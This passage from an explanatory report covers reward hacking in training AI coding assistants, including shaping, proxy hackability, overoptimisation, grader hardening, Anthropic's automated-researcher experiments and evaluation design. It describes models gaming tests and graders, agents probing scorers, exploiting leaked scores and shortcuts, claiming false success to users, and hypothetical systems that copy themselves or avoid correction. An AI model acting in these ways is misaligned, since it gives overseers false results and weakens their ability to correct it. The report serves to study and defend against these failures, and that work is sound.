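Rewards for intermediate steps make learning easier but can create new ways to game the reward. Suppose the invented assistant gets a bonus of 0.3 points each time it reproduces a reported fault, which is a sensible early step in fixing one. It could reproduce the fault, undo its work and repeat. Ten rounds would earn 3 points, compared with 1 for a successful repair.

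In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this with *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every situation a number, its potential Φ, that represents progress. The bonus for a step is γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation), where γ is the discount, a factor that makes later rewards count for less. With no discount (γ = 1), the bonus is the change in potential.

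Suppose the potential is 0 at the start, 0.3 once the assistant has reproduced the fault, 0.6 once it has found the faulty line, and 0 again when the task ends. The bonuses are +0.3, +0.3 and −0.6, which add up to zero. Undoing a step loses exactly the bonus that the step earned, so the assistant gains nothing by repeatedly doing and undoing it. Every complete attempt keeps its original total reward, so the best behaviour stays the same.

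This guarantee means that the behaviour that scores highest under the original reward will still score highest after shaping, even if that behaviour is altering the tests. Shaping also helps only when the training program gives credit to individual steps. If the program compares only the totals of eight attempts, the bonuses cancel out and shaping makes no difference.

### Work that is hard to measure

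Rewarding one part of a job can also worsen performance on the rest. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991 for employees who divide their attention among several tasks. If an employer pays a bonus for the task that is easy to measure, the employee loses money by spending time on anything else. Teachers paid for test results, for example, may spend less time on material the tests leave out. When the neglected work is important enough, the employer can do better by paying a fixed wage instead.

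Suppose the invented assistant has ten minutes for a job, and the value of its work is the minutes it spends on passing the tests multiplied by the minutes it spends on making the code easy to maintain. An even split is worth 5 × 5 = 25. If the reward depends only on the tests, the assistant gains by spending all ten minutes on them, and its work is worth 10 × 0 = 0. Real work is less extreme, but a reward based only on tests still encourages the assistant to neglect maintainability.

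The employer's fixed wage corresponds roughly to a weaker reward. A lower weight on tests and a penalty for moving away from the reference model better preserve the useful habits a model has already learned from examples of good code. The comparison is imperfect because a model does not need wages or get tired, but it does have limited time and text for each task, and training changes how it uses them.

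An alternative is to measure the neglected work too, which helps if the new measure is good. Jackson and colleagues mention a poor one, a code complexity score, which a model can improve by splitting the code into artificially small functions. Holmström and Milgrom also considered dividing the work, so that the person with a strong bonus for measurable output is not responsible for the part that is hard to measure. A company could likewise have people review a sample of the code for maintainability and keep their scores out of the reward.

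### When a proxy can be gamed

Jackson and colleagues argue that if a reward truly captures what users want, then raising it must lead to a better model. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out how demanding that condition is. They call a complete rule for behaving a *policy* and write *J*(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns. A proxy and the true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

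*J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π) < *J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) and *J*<sub>true</sub>(π) > *J*<sub>true</sub>(π′).

In other words, a change from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers what people actually want.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A reward of 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is safe, because earning a higher reward never means cleaning fewer rooms.

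Giving every room the same reward can be safe or unsafe, depending on the rooms' true values. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same reward ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

Even the safe reward for the attic and bedroom fails once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 1 and gives the owner two clean rooms. If the robot instead cleans the attic every day and the bedroom one day in ten, it earns more, 1.1 on average, but the owner gets an average of only 1.1 clean rooms.

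Skalse and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. If a system can choose among all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This is because average reward is the sum of how often the system does each thing multiplied by the reward for doing it. The system can make small changes to those frequencies, doing slightly more of one thing and less of another. If the proxy and the true reward always agree on whether such a change is an improvement, they must give the same relative value to each activity.

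A proxy reward can still be hacked even if we consider only policies that score well on it. A useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies, but language models generate words partly at random, so this exception is of little use for them.

The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the proxy disagrees with the true reward only about behaviour that training would never find. A hackable proxy does not always lead to gaming. Their proofs cover only simplified settings with a finite number of situations and actions. They recommend using learned rewards to train a system under controlled conditions and then checking the system before release.

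Almost every proxy fails this test, so the test cannot help a company choose between two of them. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) offer a more practical definition for proxies that rise and fall with the true reward under the existing policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the existing policy, according to the formal restatement in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025).

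The invented assistant's completion rate on accepted tasks fails this test. Declining every hard task maximises the rate but cuts completed tasks from 72,000 a day to 63,000. A proxy would pass if the policy that maximised it completed 75,000 tasks a day, even if the best policy under a perfect reward could have completed 80,000.

### How far to push a proxy

An imperfect proxy can still be useful if training stops early enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the benefit rises and then falls. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large *reward model*, a model that scores answers, in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels, optimised against the proxies, and checked the results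 with the gold model.

They optimised by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n* sampling, which keeps whichever of the language model's *n* answers the proxy scores highest. For both methods, they measured the distance *d* from the original model as the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The constants α and β in their formulas depend on the proxy and the method, and each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

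| Method | Gain in gold score | Distance at the peak | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | *d*(α − β*d*) | α/2β | α²/4β |
| Reinforcement learning | *d*(α − β ln *d*) | e<sup>α/β − 1</sup> | βe<sup>α/β − 1</sup> |

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-*n*, choosing the best of 10 answers gains 0.83. The gain reaches its peak of 1 at a distance of 2, or about 147 answers. It then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000, although the proxy's score keeps rising. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain reaches its peak of about 1.36 at a distance of 2.7 and falls to zero at about 7.4.

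One of Gao and colleagues' test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it a good score of 0.48. Of a hundred, the proxy scored an answer about a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold model gave it −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and the proxy again picked a better answer from 30,000, but the averages over many questions followed the curves closely. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

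They link the two constants to two kinds of error. If a proxy is the true score plus random noise, some of the apparent improvement is luck, and they associate this loss with α. When the noise varies as much as the true score, only half the apparent gain is real, but the true score still rises. Its eventual decline, which β governs, mostly comes from answers unlike those in the proxy's training examples. For instance, longer answers may be better within those examples, so the proxy gives high scores to answers far longer than anyone wants.

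Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies and more data reduced over-optimisation, although training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved the proxies. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at nearly the same distance. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

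They also calculated the benefit of retraining the proxy on fresh judgements as the model changes. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, covering a distance *d* in *k* rounds adds β*d* ln *k* to the final gain. This supports collecting new data often, as in Cursor's loop, but only to fix errors that new data can correct. The experiment treated the gold model's judgement as the truth, but real users may approve of answers that merely look right, and more of their votes would repeat the mistake.

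Later researchers have found similar curves elsewhere. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Using GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard, they found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, so removing the reward model does not prevent overoptimization. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent it either, and may have made it worse.

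*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the amount of data to the theory. In its model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developers allow. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so *K* should grow with ln *M*. A smaller *K* leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Under this rule, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by only about 25%.

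The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square-root formula fitted well, even when a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking, although a plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy about equally well. The experiments did not test human preferences or train the language model itself. The formula leaves out how far lessons from one request carry over to another, so a company can use it to decide how quickly to raise the allowance but not where to set it.

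A company has no gold model for its own users. For the invented assistant's developers, the closest substitute is the sample of repairs they check a week later. They could compare checkpoints on that sample and stop training where the results peak, even if the reward is still rising.

### Rewards from measured outcomes

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that rewards should depend less on people's opinions of an action and more on its consequences. In their view, if an expert judges an answer before seeing its results, the system cannot discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They propose *grounded rewards*, which come from measurable events in the world. A health assistant might learn from heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. People's reports can also be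 grounded if they describe consequences, such as whether a cake tasted good.

No single measurement covers everything a user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest learning the reward at two levels. At the lower level, the system maximises a combination of grounded signals. At the upper level, a neural network sets that combination to suit the user's goal, and the user's satisfaction is used to adjust it over time. A small amount of human feedback could then steer a large amount of independent learning.

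For the invented assistant, the lower level might combine tests, kept edits and repairs that last a week. If programmers complained about flattery, the upper level could cut the weight on approval from 0.6 to 0.4, and candid answers would again score higher than flattering ones. But if they enjoyed the flattery and reported high satisfaction, the upper level would raise the weight.

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the plan fails for very capable systems because they can raise any measurement in unwanted ways. An assistant rewarded for the user's step count could attach the fitness tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for exam results could bribe the examiner. If the reward includes signs of happiness or distress, the system can increase it by pressuring people to display the signs that score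 well. Adjusting the weights of these measurements does not help if every available combination leads to dangerous behaviour. Byrnes admits that he may have misread the brief description of the two-level design.

Byrnes also argues that even a well-chosen reward may correct a system too late. A system that plans ahead relies on its own learned estimate of which outcomes are good, and that estimate can be wrong in new situations. The reward corrects it only after the system has acted. That is soon enough for most mistakes, but it would be too late if the plan was to copy itself elsewhere or to alter the reward. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he adds that rewards in this kind of system are computer code and lack the flexibility of instructions in ordinary language.

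Silver and Sutton anticipated part of this criticism. They compare their design to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when they see someone gaming the system. They argue that a reward for making paperclips could change in response to people's concern long before the paperclips used up the Earth's resources. They also expect learning from physical experience to be slow, because experiments such as drug trials take time. They accept that people have fewer chances to intervene when a system acts on its own for longer, and that their approach does not guarantee perfect alignment. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that he does not claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe needs an enormous amount of research.

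The disagreement is about whether people will still be able to correct the system when they find a mistake. Byrnes agrees that the usual cycle of training a system, seeing what goes wrong and changing the reward works today, and he expects it to keep working for current kinds of language model. He thinks it will fail when a system can predict that its developers would change it and can plan to avoid that. Neither Silver and Sutton's sketch nor Byrnes's argument includes an experiment on the two-level design.

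Some evidence supports a milder version of Byrnes's concern. In the simulated booking conversations described earlier, a small model learned to make false claims of success because users rewarded them. User feedback at the upper level would have the same weakness. For a coding assistant whose developers can restore an old checkpoint, grounded outcomes still improve on approval alone, as long as the developers also check the outcomes in a way the assistant cannot influence.

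### Treating the reward as evidence

Silver and Sutton's system acts on its current reward and relies on people to correct it afterwards. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way for a system to be cautious before it acts. The system should treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

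The method assumes that a designer is likely to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains. For each of many possible true goals, the system estimates how likely the designer would have been to write the chosen reward. It then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, to calculate a probability for each goal. Goals that differ only in situations missing from training remain about as plausible as they were before.

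Suppose the developers of the invented assistant wrote "1 point if the tests pass" while working with projects where the assistant could not change the tests. They may have wanted passing tests by any means, or working code and untouched tests. Both goals would have led to the same behaviour in those projects, so the written reward is not evidence for one over the other. If the two goals were equally likely at the start, each still has a probability of 50%.

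The assistant then works on a project where it can edit the tests. Changing a test always produces a pass, while trying to fix the code works 60% of the time.

| Action | Written reward | If any pass will do | If the tests must stay untouched | Average over both goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alter the test | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Repair the code | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An assistant that maximised the written reward would alter the test. One that considered both possible goals would repair the code, as would an even more cautious one that considered only the worst case. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an extension in which the system asks the user about situations where it is very uncertain.

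Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their method reduced harmful side effects and reward hacking in experiments. It requires a list of possible goals, a starting probability for each and enough computing power to compare them. These are all much harder to supply for open-ended programming than for a small simulated world. If no goal on the list includes leaving the tests alone, the method gives the assistant no reason to avoid changing them.

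The two proposals could work together, since user feedback can correct goals that the designer never thought of, and uncertainty can prevent some damage before the feedback arrives. Developers can also apply the idea of uncertainty without the mathematics, by recording the kinds of project for which they wrote a reward. Staff can then treat a high score on any other kind of project as unverified until someone has looked at the work.

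## Building tasks and graders that are hard to cheat

A programmer asks the invented assistant to correct the dates on some invoices. Its fix passes every test, but a week later a customer complains that invoices from the last day of the month still have the wrong date. The company can turn this failure into a training task, which later versions of the assistant will attempt many times. The task consists of an instruction, a grader and a *training environment* (the software the assistant works in), and a fault in any of them affects every attempt.

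### From a failure to a task

Engineers first rebuild the situation by restoring the billing program to the version the programmer had, loading invoices that trigger the fault, and giving the assistant its usual tools. Cursor trains its coding model in the same harness that customers use, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. If the customer has not agreed to the use of its code, engineers can instead write a small billing program with the same fault.

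Task designers also have to remove anything that gives away the answer, such as a later version of the code that contains the fix. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to evaluations that applies equally well to training tasks, recommends starting every attempt from a clean copy of the environment. Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading about earlier attempts in a project's version history.

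Anthropic suggests that two experts working separately should agree on whether an answer passes, so a task's instruction has to cover everything the grader checks. METR found that some of its own tasks told models to reach a certain score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction failed, doing worse than those that ignored it. Training on such a task would teach a model to ignore instructions.

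But real requests are often vague. The median request in Cursor's internal test set is 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. An assistant that trains only on fully specified tasks gets no practice with ordinary requests. Engineers can keep the programmer's short message as the task if the grader accepts every reasonable reading of it.

The grader should check the result rather than the assistant's account of it. In the invoice task, it could produce invoices for several dates, including the last day of the month, and compare the printed dates with the correct ones. Anthropic advises against requiring particular steps, because agents often find valid methods that the designer did not expect. It also recommends writing a reference solution that is known to be correct and must pass the grader, and including cases where the right response is to do nothing. If every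 training task contained a date error, the assistant might learn to change dates that were already correct.

A programmer attempts the task without having seen the reference solution or the grader. If the attempt fails, the instruction may be missing something. If the programmer's repair works but the grader rejects it, the grader is too narrow.

### Choosing a grader

Chen and colleagues rank graders from most to least reliable: formal verifiers, tests and other checks that run the work, learned judges, and a model's assessment of itself. They describe rubrics, or lists of written criteria, as a middle ground between formal verifiers and judges that give a free-form opinion.

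| Grader | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Whether a proof or program satisfies a precise mathematical statement | The statement may leave out what people want, and few tasks can be stated this way |
| Unit tests | Whether the program gives the right result in chosen cases | Wrong code can pass if it fails only in other cases |
| Rubric scored by a model | Whether the work meets each written criterion | The model may misjudge a criterion, or the list may omit an important one |
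| Learned reward model | How good the answer is, as predicted from earlier judgements | It can favour length or style, and it is unreliable on unfamiliar answers |
| Self-assessment | The system's confidence, or the agreement among its own answers | Confident mistakes score well |

Systems with more reliable graders have generally improved more, though Chen and colleagues call this "not a measured law". But the more reliable graders cover fewer tasks. A proof checker cannot assess whether an explanation is clear, for example, so developers often have to combine several kinds of grader. For the invoice task, tests could check the dates, a model could score the explanation against a rubric, and people could review a sample of both.

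An experiment that Chen and colleagues cite shows the weakness of self-assessment. Models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round restored progress.

A rubric's reliability depends on the model that applies it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of judgements, while GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger grader, agreed on 92%. Training against the stronger grader led to less gaming, but throughout training that grader still gave credit for some criteria that the panel judged unmet.

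Engineers can test a grader by altering known correct solutions and checking its verdicts. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, did this with some changes that should not matter and others that should cause failure. Faults can still emerge during training. When the *Gaia2* grader served as a reward, the agent learned to write output that confused the model judge into passing it. Adding a check on the style of the output stopped this.

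### Attacking the grader

It takes less work to find such faults before training, when engineers can instruct a model to pass the grader without doing the task and then fix whatever flaws it exploits. Rajan (2026) tried this in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, using 49 tasks based on real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 found an incorrect bug fix that passed the tests in 22.4% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one in 57.8% of the same tasks, so a more capable model may be able to cheat a grader that a weaker model could not.

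An attack that passes the grader may be a correct solution. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference solution, 31% of its supposed exploits were the correct fix. Of the tests that a model wrote to block exploits, 61.9% also rejected the reference solution. Rajan recommends keeping each new test only if the reference solution passes it and the exploit fails it.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process. They first moved the grader to a separate machine and copied only the agent's finished work to it. One model then attacked the grader with full knowledge of its code, and another proposed a repair. The system accepted a repair only after a review, a check that known honest solutions still passed, and a new blind solve. Then the attacks resumed. In one task, the blind solve caught a repair that accepted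 all 11 known solutions but would have rejected a new, equally valid one.

A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, carried out this process on 102 computer tasks. The researchers then told stronger models, including Claude Opus 5, to cheat. The table gives the share of Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

| Grader | Cheating without the grader's code | Cheating with the grader's code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
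| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Isolated | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Isolated and repaired | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Isolated and repaired, with no checks on repairs | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

Unchecked repairs blocked slightly more cheating, but they also rejected much more honest work. These figures measure how vulnerable the graders were to a model told to cheat. They don't show how often a model would cheat without being told to.

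Designers should keep the correct answers, the scoring code and the logs outside the system's reach. Making logs and grading scripts read-only, as described earlier, is only part of this. The system should also be unable to read the answers and the code, since access to the code raised successful cheating from 12.1% to 63.1% even after the repairs. Agents may look for this information on their own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scorer worked.

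How much a weak grader harms training is less certain. Rajan examined 873 examples from an open coding agent's training data that had passed their tests with code that differed from the reference fix. Model reviewers judged 6.9% of them wrong. But Rajan cites a preregistered experiment on short programming problems in which training with leaky tests changed later performance by only 0.20 points. Zeng and colleagues have not yet tested whether their repaired graders reduce gaming during training.

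### Setting the difficulty

As noted earlier, a system learns nothing from a task that it always or never solves, because every attempt gets the same score. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts include both a pass and a failure is

1 − *p*<sup>*n*</sup> − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With a 2% success rate, eight attempts have a 15% chance of including both a success and a failure. The chance rises to 73% with 64 attempts and 92% with 128.

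These numbers help explain what developers ask for. For the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that build training tasks, and published the results in early 2026. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because some of the 0% tasks become learnable as the model improves. Developers might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. The results are still mixed at that point, but the model has less left to learn from the task.

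A task with a zero pass rate needs investigation because it may be broken. Interviewees were willing to keep such a task if a person had solved it blind.

Very hard tasks also need stricter graders. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. If the invented assistant makes 10,000 attempts at tasks it solves 30% of the time, the grader accepts 3,000 correct answers and 140 wrong ones. On tasks it solves only 2% of the time, the grader accepts 200 correct answers and 196 wrong ones, so almost half the rewarded work is wrong.

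The rule about equal scores has an exception when the reward includes more than success. Suppose eight attempts all succeed, but a small length penalty gives four a score of 1.00 and four a score of 0.99. Some training programs divide each attempt's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation. This turns a difference of 0.005 into 1, as large as if four attempts had passed and four had failed. Cursor leaves out the division for this reason, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*.

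### Cost and quality control

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to gaming as the most important mark of quality, even though models had become less prone to gaming over the previous year. One founder said that checking for gaming takes many rounds of revision. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, but especially complex software tasks occasionally cost $20,000. A realistic copy of a workplace application, which can support hundreds of tasks, could cost about $300,000.

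The computing used to train on a task can cost more than the task itself. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 for one training run and $2,400 if developers use the task in five runs. If 10% of a company's 1,000 tasks had faulty graders, it would spend $240,000 on computing for those tasks. Erdil and colleagues sell expensive, hand-made tasks, and they based the estimate on retail prices and a forecast that attempts will get longer. Still, their argument that a cheap task can waste a lot of computing does not depend on the exact figure.

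According to the interviewees, the main bottleneck is maintaining quality while producing more tasks. They say finding experts is easier than managing them and checking that they haven't given the work to a language model. The interviewees are few and mostly anonymous, and some sell quality control, but the time spent repairing faulty tasks also suggests that quality is hard to maintain. Rajan notes that the maintainers of one faulty public coding benchmark spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 tasks, or about 50 minutes per task.

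### Anthropic's automated researchers

The Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier, in which agents recovered 97% of a performance gap, shows how well agents can do on a carefully built task and how hard it is to close every loophole. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open research problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. People would face a similar problem if they had to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

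The researchers measured success by *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (strong model's score after weak teaching − weak teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's score after training on correct answers − weak teacher's score).

A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. For example, if the teacher scored 60% and a strong model trained on correct answers scored 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean a score of 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

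In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in separate workspaces, shared their findings and code, and reached 0.97 within five days. This took a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because they could invent methods while the researchers were tuning existing ones.

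In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), people chose the problem, wrote the scoring, built the datasets and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and did much worse, although they still reached almost three times the human result.

Wen and colleagues followed the design rule closely. They removed the correct answers from the agents' workspaces, scored predictions on a remote server and kept the important logs elsewhere, but the agents still gamed the task. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. In the coding task, agents grouped solutions by the model that wrote them, since some models were right more often. They also bypassed the teacher by running the code to see whether it worked. None of the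 researchers had predicted these shortcuts, and agents found new ones after each repair. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

The score also leaked information. An agent could change one prediction, resubmit, and tell from the new score whether the change was right. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. They also trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the best result. If chance alone moves the PGR with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 100 runs will score about 0.05 above the method's average.

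Limiting submissions hardly helped, because both tricks can work with a few well-chosen attempts. The limit made a difference only at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours, too few for useful research. At any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. A coarser score that didn't change when a single answer changed would leak less information. Instructions are a weak substitute for such measures. A commenter on *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* told Claude that its true goal was to do well on a hidden test, but Claude's last 13 submissions still used the same method with different random starting points.

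Results on new data are better evidence because the agents could query the main test so often. Wen and colleagues applied the two most promising methods to mathematics and code, changing only the methods' settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, which could have been due to chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had reached a PGR of 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 may never have been tested on the production system.

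### Whether evaluation is the new bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Anthropic says only that this could happen. The experiment gives the claim some support, because an hour of an agent's work cost only about $22, while the researchers put substantial effort into the datasets and still failed to foresee the shortcuts. But they did not report how many hours people spent on the scoring or how many the agents saved, so we can't tell from the experiment which kind of work now limits progress. The researchers also attribute the production result to a weak signal from the model, which is a problem with the method, not the evaluation.

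Anthropic chose a problem that was unusually easy to score. A later project, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), covered ten kinds of failure, all measurable with existing benchmarks or automated audits. Its results may not extend to open-ended research, which nobody yet knows how to score reliably, and its methods could have damaged abilities that nobody measured. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that people miss.

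AI can do part of the work of building graders, as Zeng and colleagues' repairs show. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes graders and improves its own method. Only four of its 32 rounds of proposed changes produced a change that passed testing on separate tasks. The system also rejected any edit that named a particular task or benchmark, because such edits could raise the score without making the graders better in general.

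Choosing a problem is a separate job from grading the work on it. Chen and colleagues point out that a system can have an honest, reliable grader and still work on a question that is no longer worth answering. The invented assistant's developers could not use even a perfect grader for invoice dates to find out whether programmers needed more help with something else.

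## Keeping evaluations valid as the system changes

Suppose the invented assistant's developers build a good grader, train the assistant against it for a month and see the score rise. The rise could mean that the assistant is completing more tasks, or only that the grader is accepting more of its wrong work.

At the start of the month, the assistant completes 72,000 of its 100,000 daily tasks, and the grader wrongly passes 1,400 of the 28,000 failures, so the reported success rate is 73.4%. If training leaves the number of completed tasks unchanged but teaches the assistant to get 5,400 failures past the grader, the reported rate rises to 77.4%. Held-out tasks will show the same false improvement if the same grader scores them, because the assistant will make the same kinds of mistake on new tasks. To certify the result, the company needs tasks that were not used in training and a separate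 way of scoring them, such as review by engineers.

### Four sets of tests

Fixed tasks allow a fair comparison with last year's version, but they gradually stop resembling what users ask for. Any test that developers consult regularly also begins to influence what they build. A company can meet these conflicting needs by keeping four sets of tasks.

| Set | Contents | When to run it | What it measures |
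|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference set | The same tasks every time | Every checkpoint | Change from one version to the next |
| Refreshed set | Tasks from recent use | Every checkpoint, with new tasks every few months | Performance on what users want now |
| Sealed set | Tasks that nobody who trains the system has seen | A few times a year | Whether the other scores have become inflated |
| Guard set | Behaviour that nobody is trying to improve | Every checkpoint | Side effects of training |

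If the assistant's fixed set had 1,000 tasks in the usual mix, only 300 would be hard, and the success rate on those would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way (at 95% confidence). With 500 tasks of each kind, the margin on hard tasks would fall to 4 points. The developers could then weight the results back to 70% easy and 30% hard, and the overall margin would stay at about 2 points.

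The software around the model has to stay the same too, or a change in that software could look like a change in the model. Cursor runs each evaluation on a fixed version of its production software and combines several passes through the tasks, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*.

CursorBench is a test set that Cursor's staff update regularly. Tasks in its third version involve changing more than twice as many files and lines of code as earlier ones. Because the tasks come from the company's own engineers, they are less likely to appear in public training data, but they may not reflect how customers work. Cursor also consults CursorBench before each release. At several releases a day, even a private test can influence hundreds of decisions within a few months.

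That is the reason for a sealed set. Someone outside the training team should hold it and report only whether a new version met the release threshold, since a detailed score would help developers tune the system to the test. A growing gap between scores on the visible and sealed sets can also indicate gaming. After the sealed set has been used a few times, the holder can move its tasks to the reference set and commission new ones.

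The guard set covers behaviors that the reward leaves out, which training can improve or worsen. During training, Composer 2 began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times it used none of its tools except the terminal. Cursor now separately tests whether the model edits code when the user only asked a question, and how it handles interruptions.

Detecting rare behaviour requires a large guard set. If the invented assistant deletes no tests in 300 guard tasks, its true deletion rate could still be as high as 1%, because a system with that rate would complete 300 tasks without a deletion about 5% of the time. At 100,000 tasks a day, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 deletions a day.

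### Retiring, replacing and versioning tests

A test can stop being useful because of *saturation*, *contamination* or faulty grading. In a saturated test, scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate good versions from better ones, so the company needs harder tasks. Contamination means that the model was trained on the test's tasks or answers, so the company needs new tasks that it has kept private. A faulty grader rejects correct work or accepts wrong work. Engineers can often keep the tasks in that case, but they have to repair the grader and rescore earlier versions.

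The evaluation set should get a new version number whenever its tasks, grader or harness change, and the company should then run the old checkpoint on the new version. Suppose last month's assistant scored 60% on version 1 of the refreshed set and scores 50% on version 2. If this month's assistant scores 54% on version 2, it is four points better than last month's, even though 54% is lower than the original 60%.

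Staff should write down the reasons for removing a task before they see the results, and apply them to passes as well as failures. Developers tend to investigate the tasks their system failed. Suppose the assistant passes 720 of 1,000 tasks, and faulty tasks produced the wrong verdict for 5% of the passes and 5% of the failures. Removing all 50 faulty tasks leaves the score at 72%. Removing only the 14 among the failures raises it to 73%, although the assistant has not improved.

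A task that every recent version solves no longer measures progress, but it can move to the guard set, where a failure would show that an update had damaged an old ability.

### The SWE-bench audits

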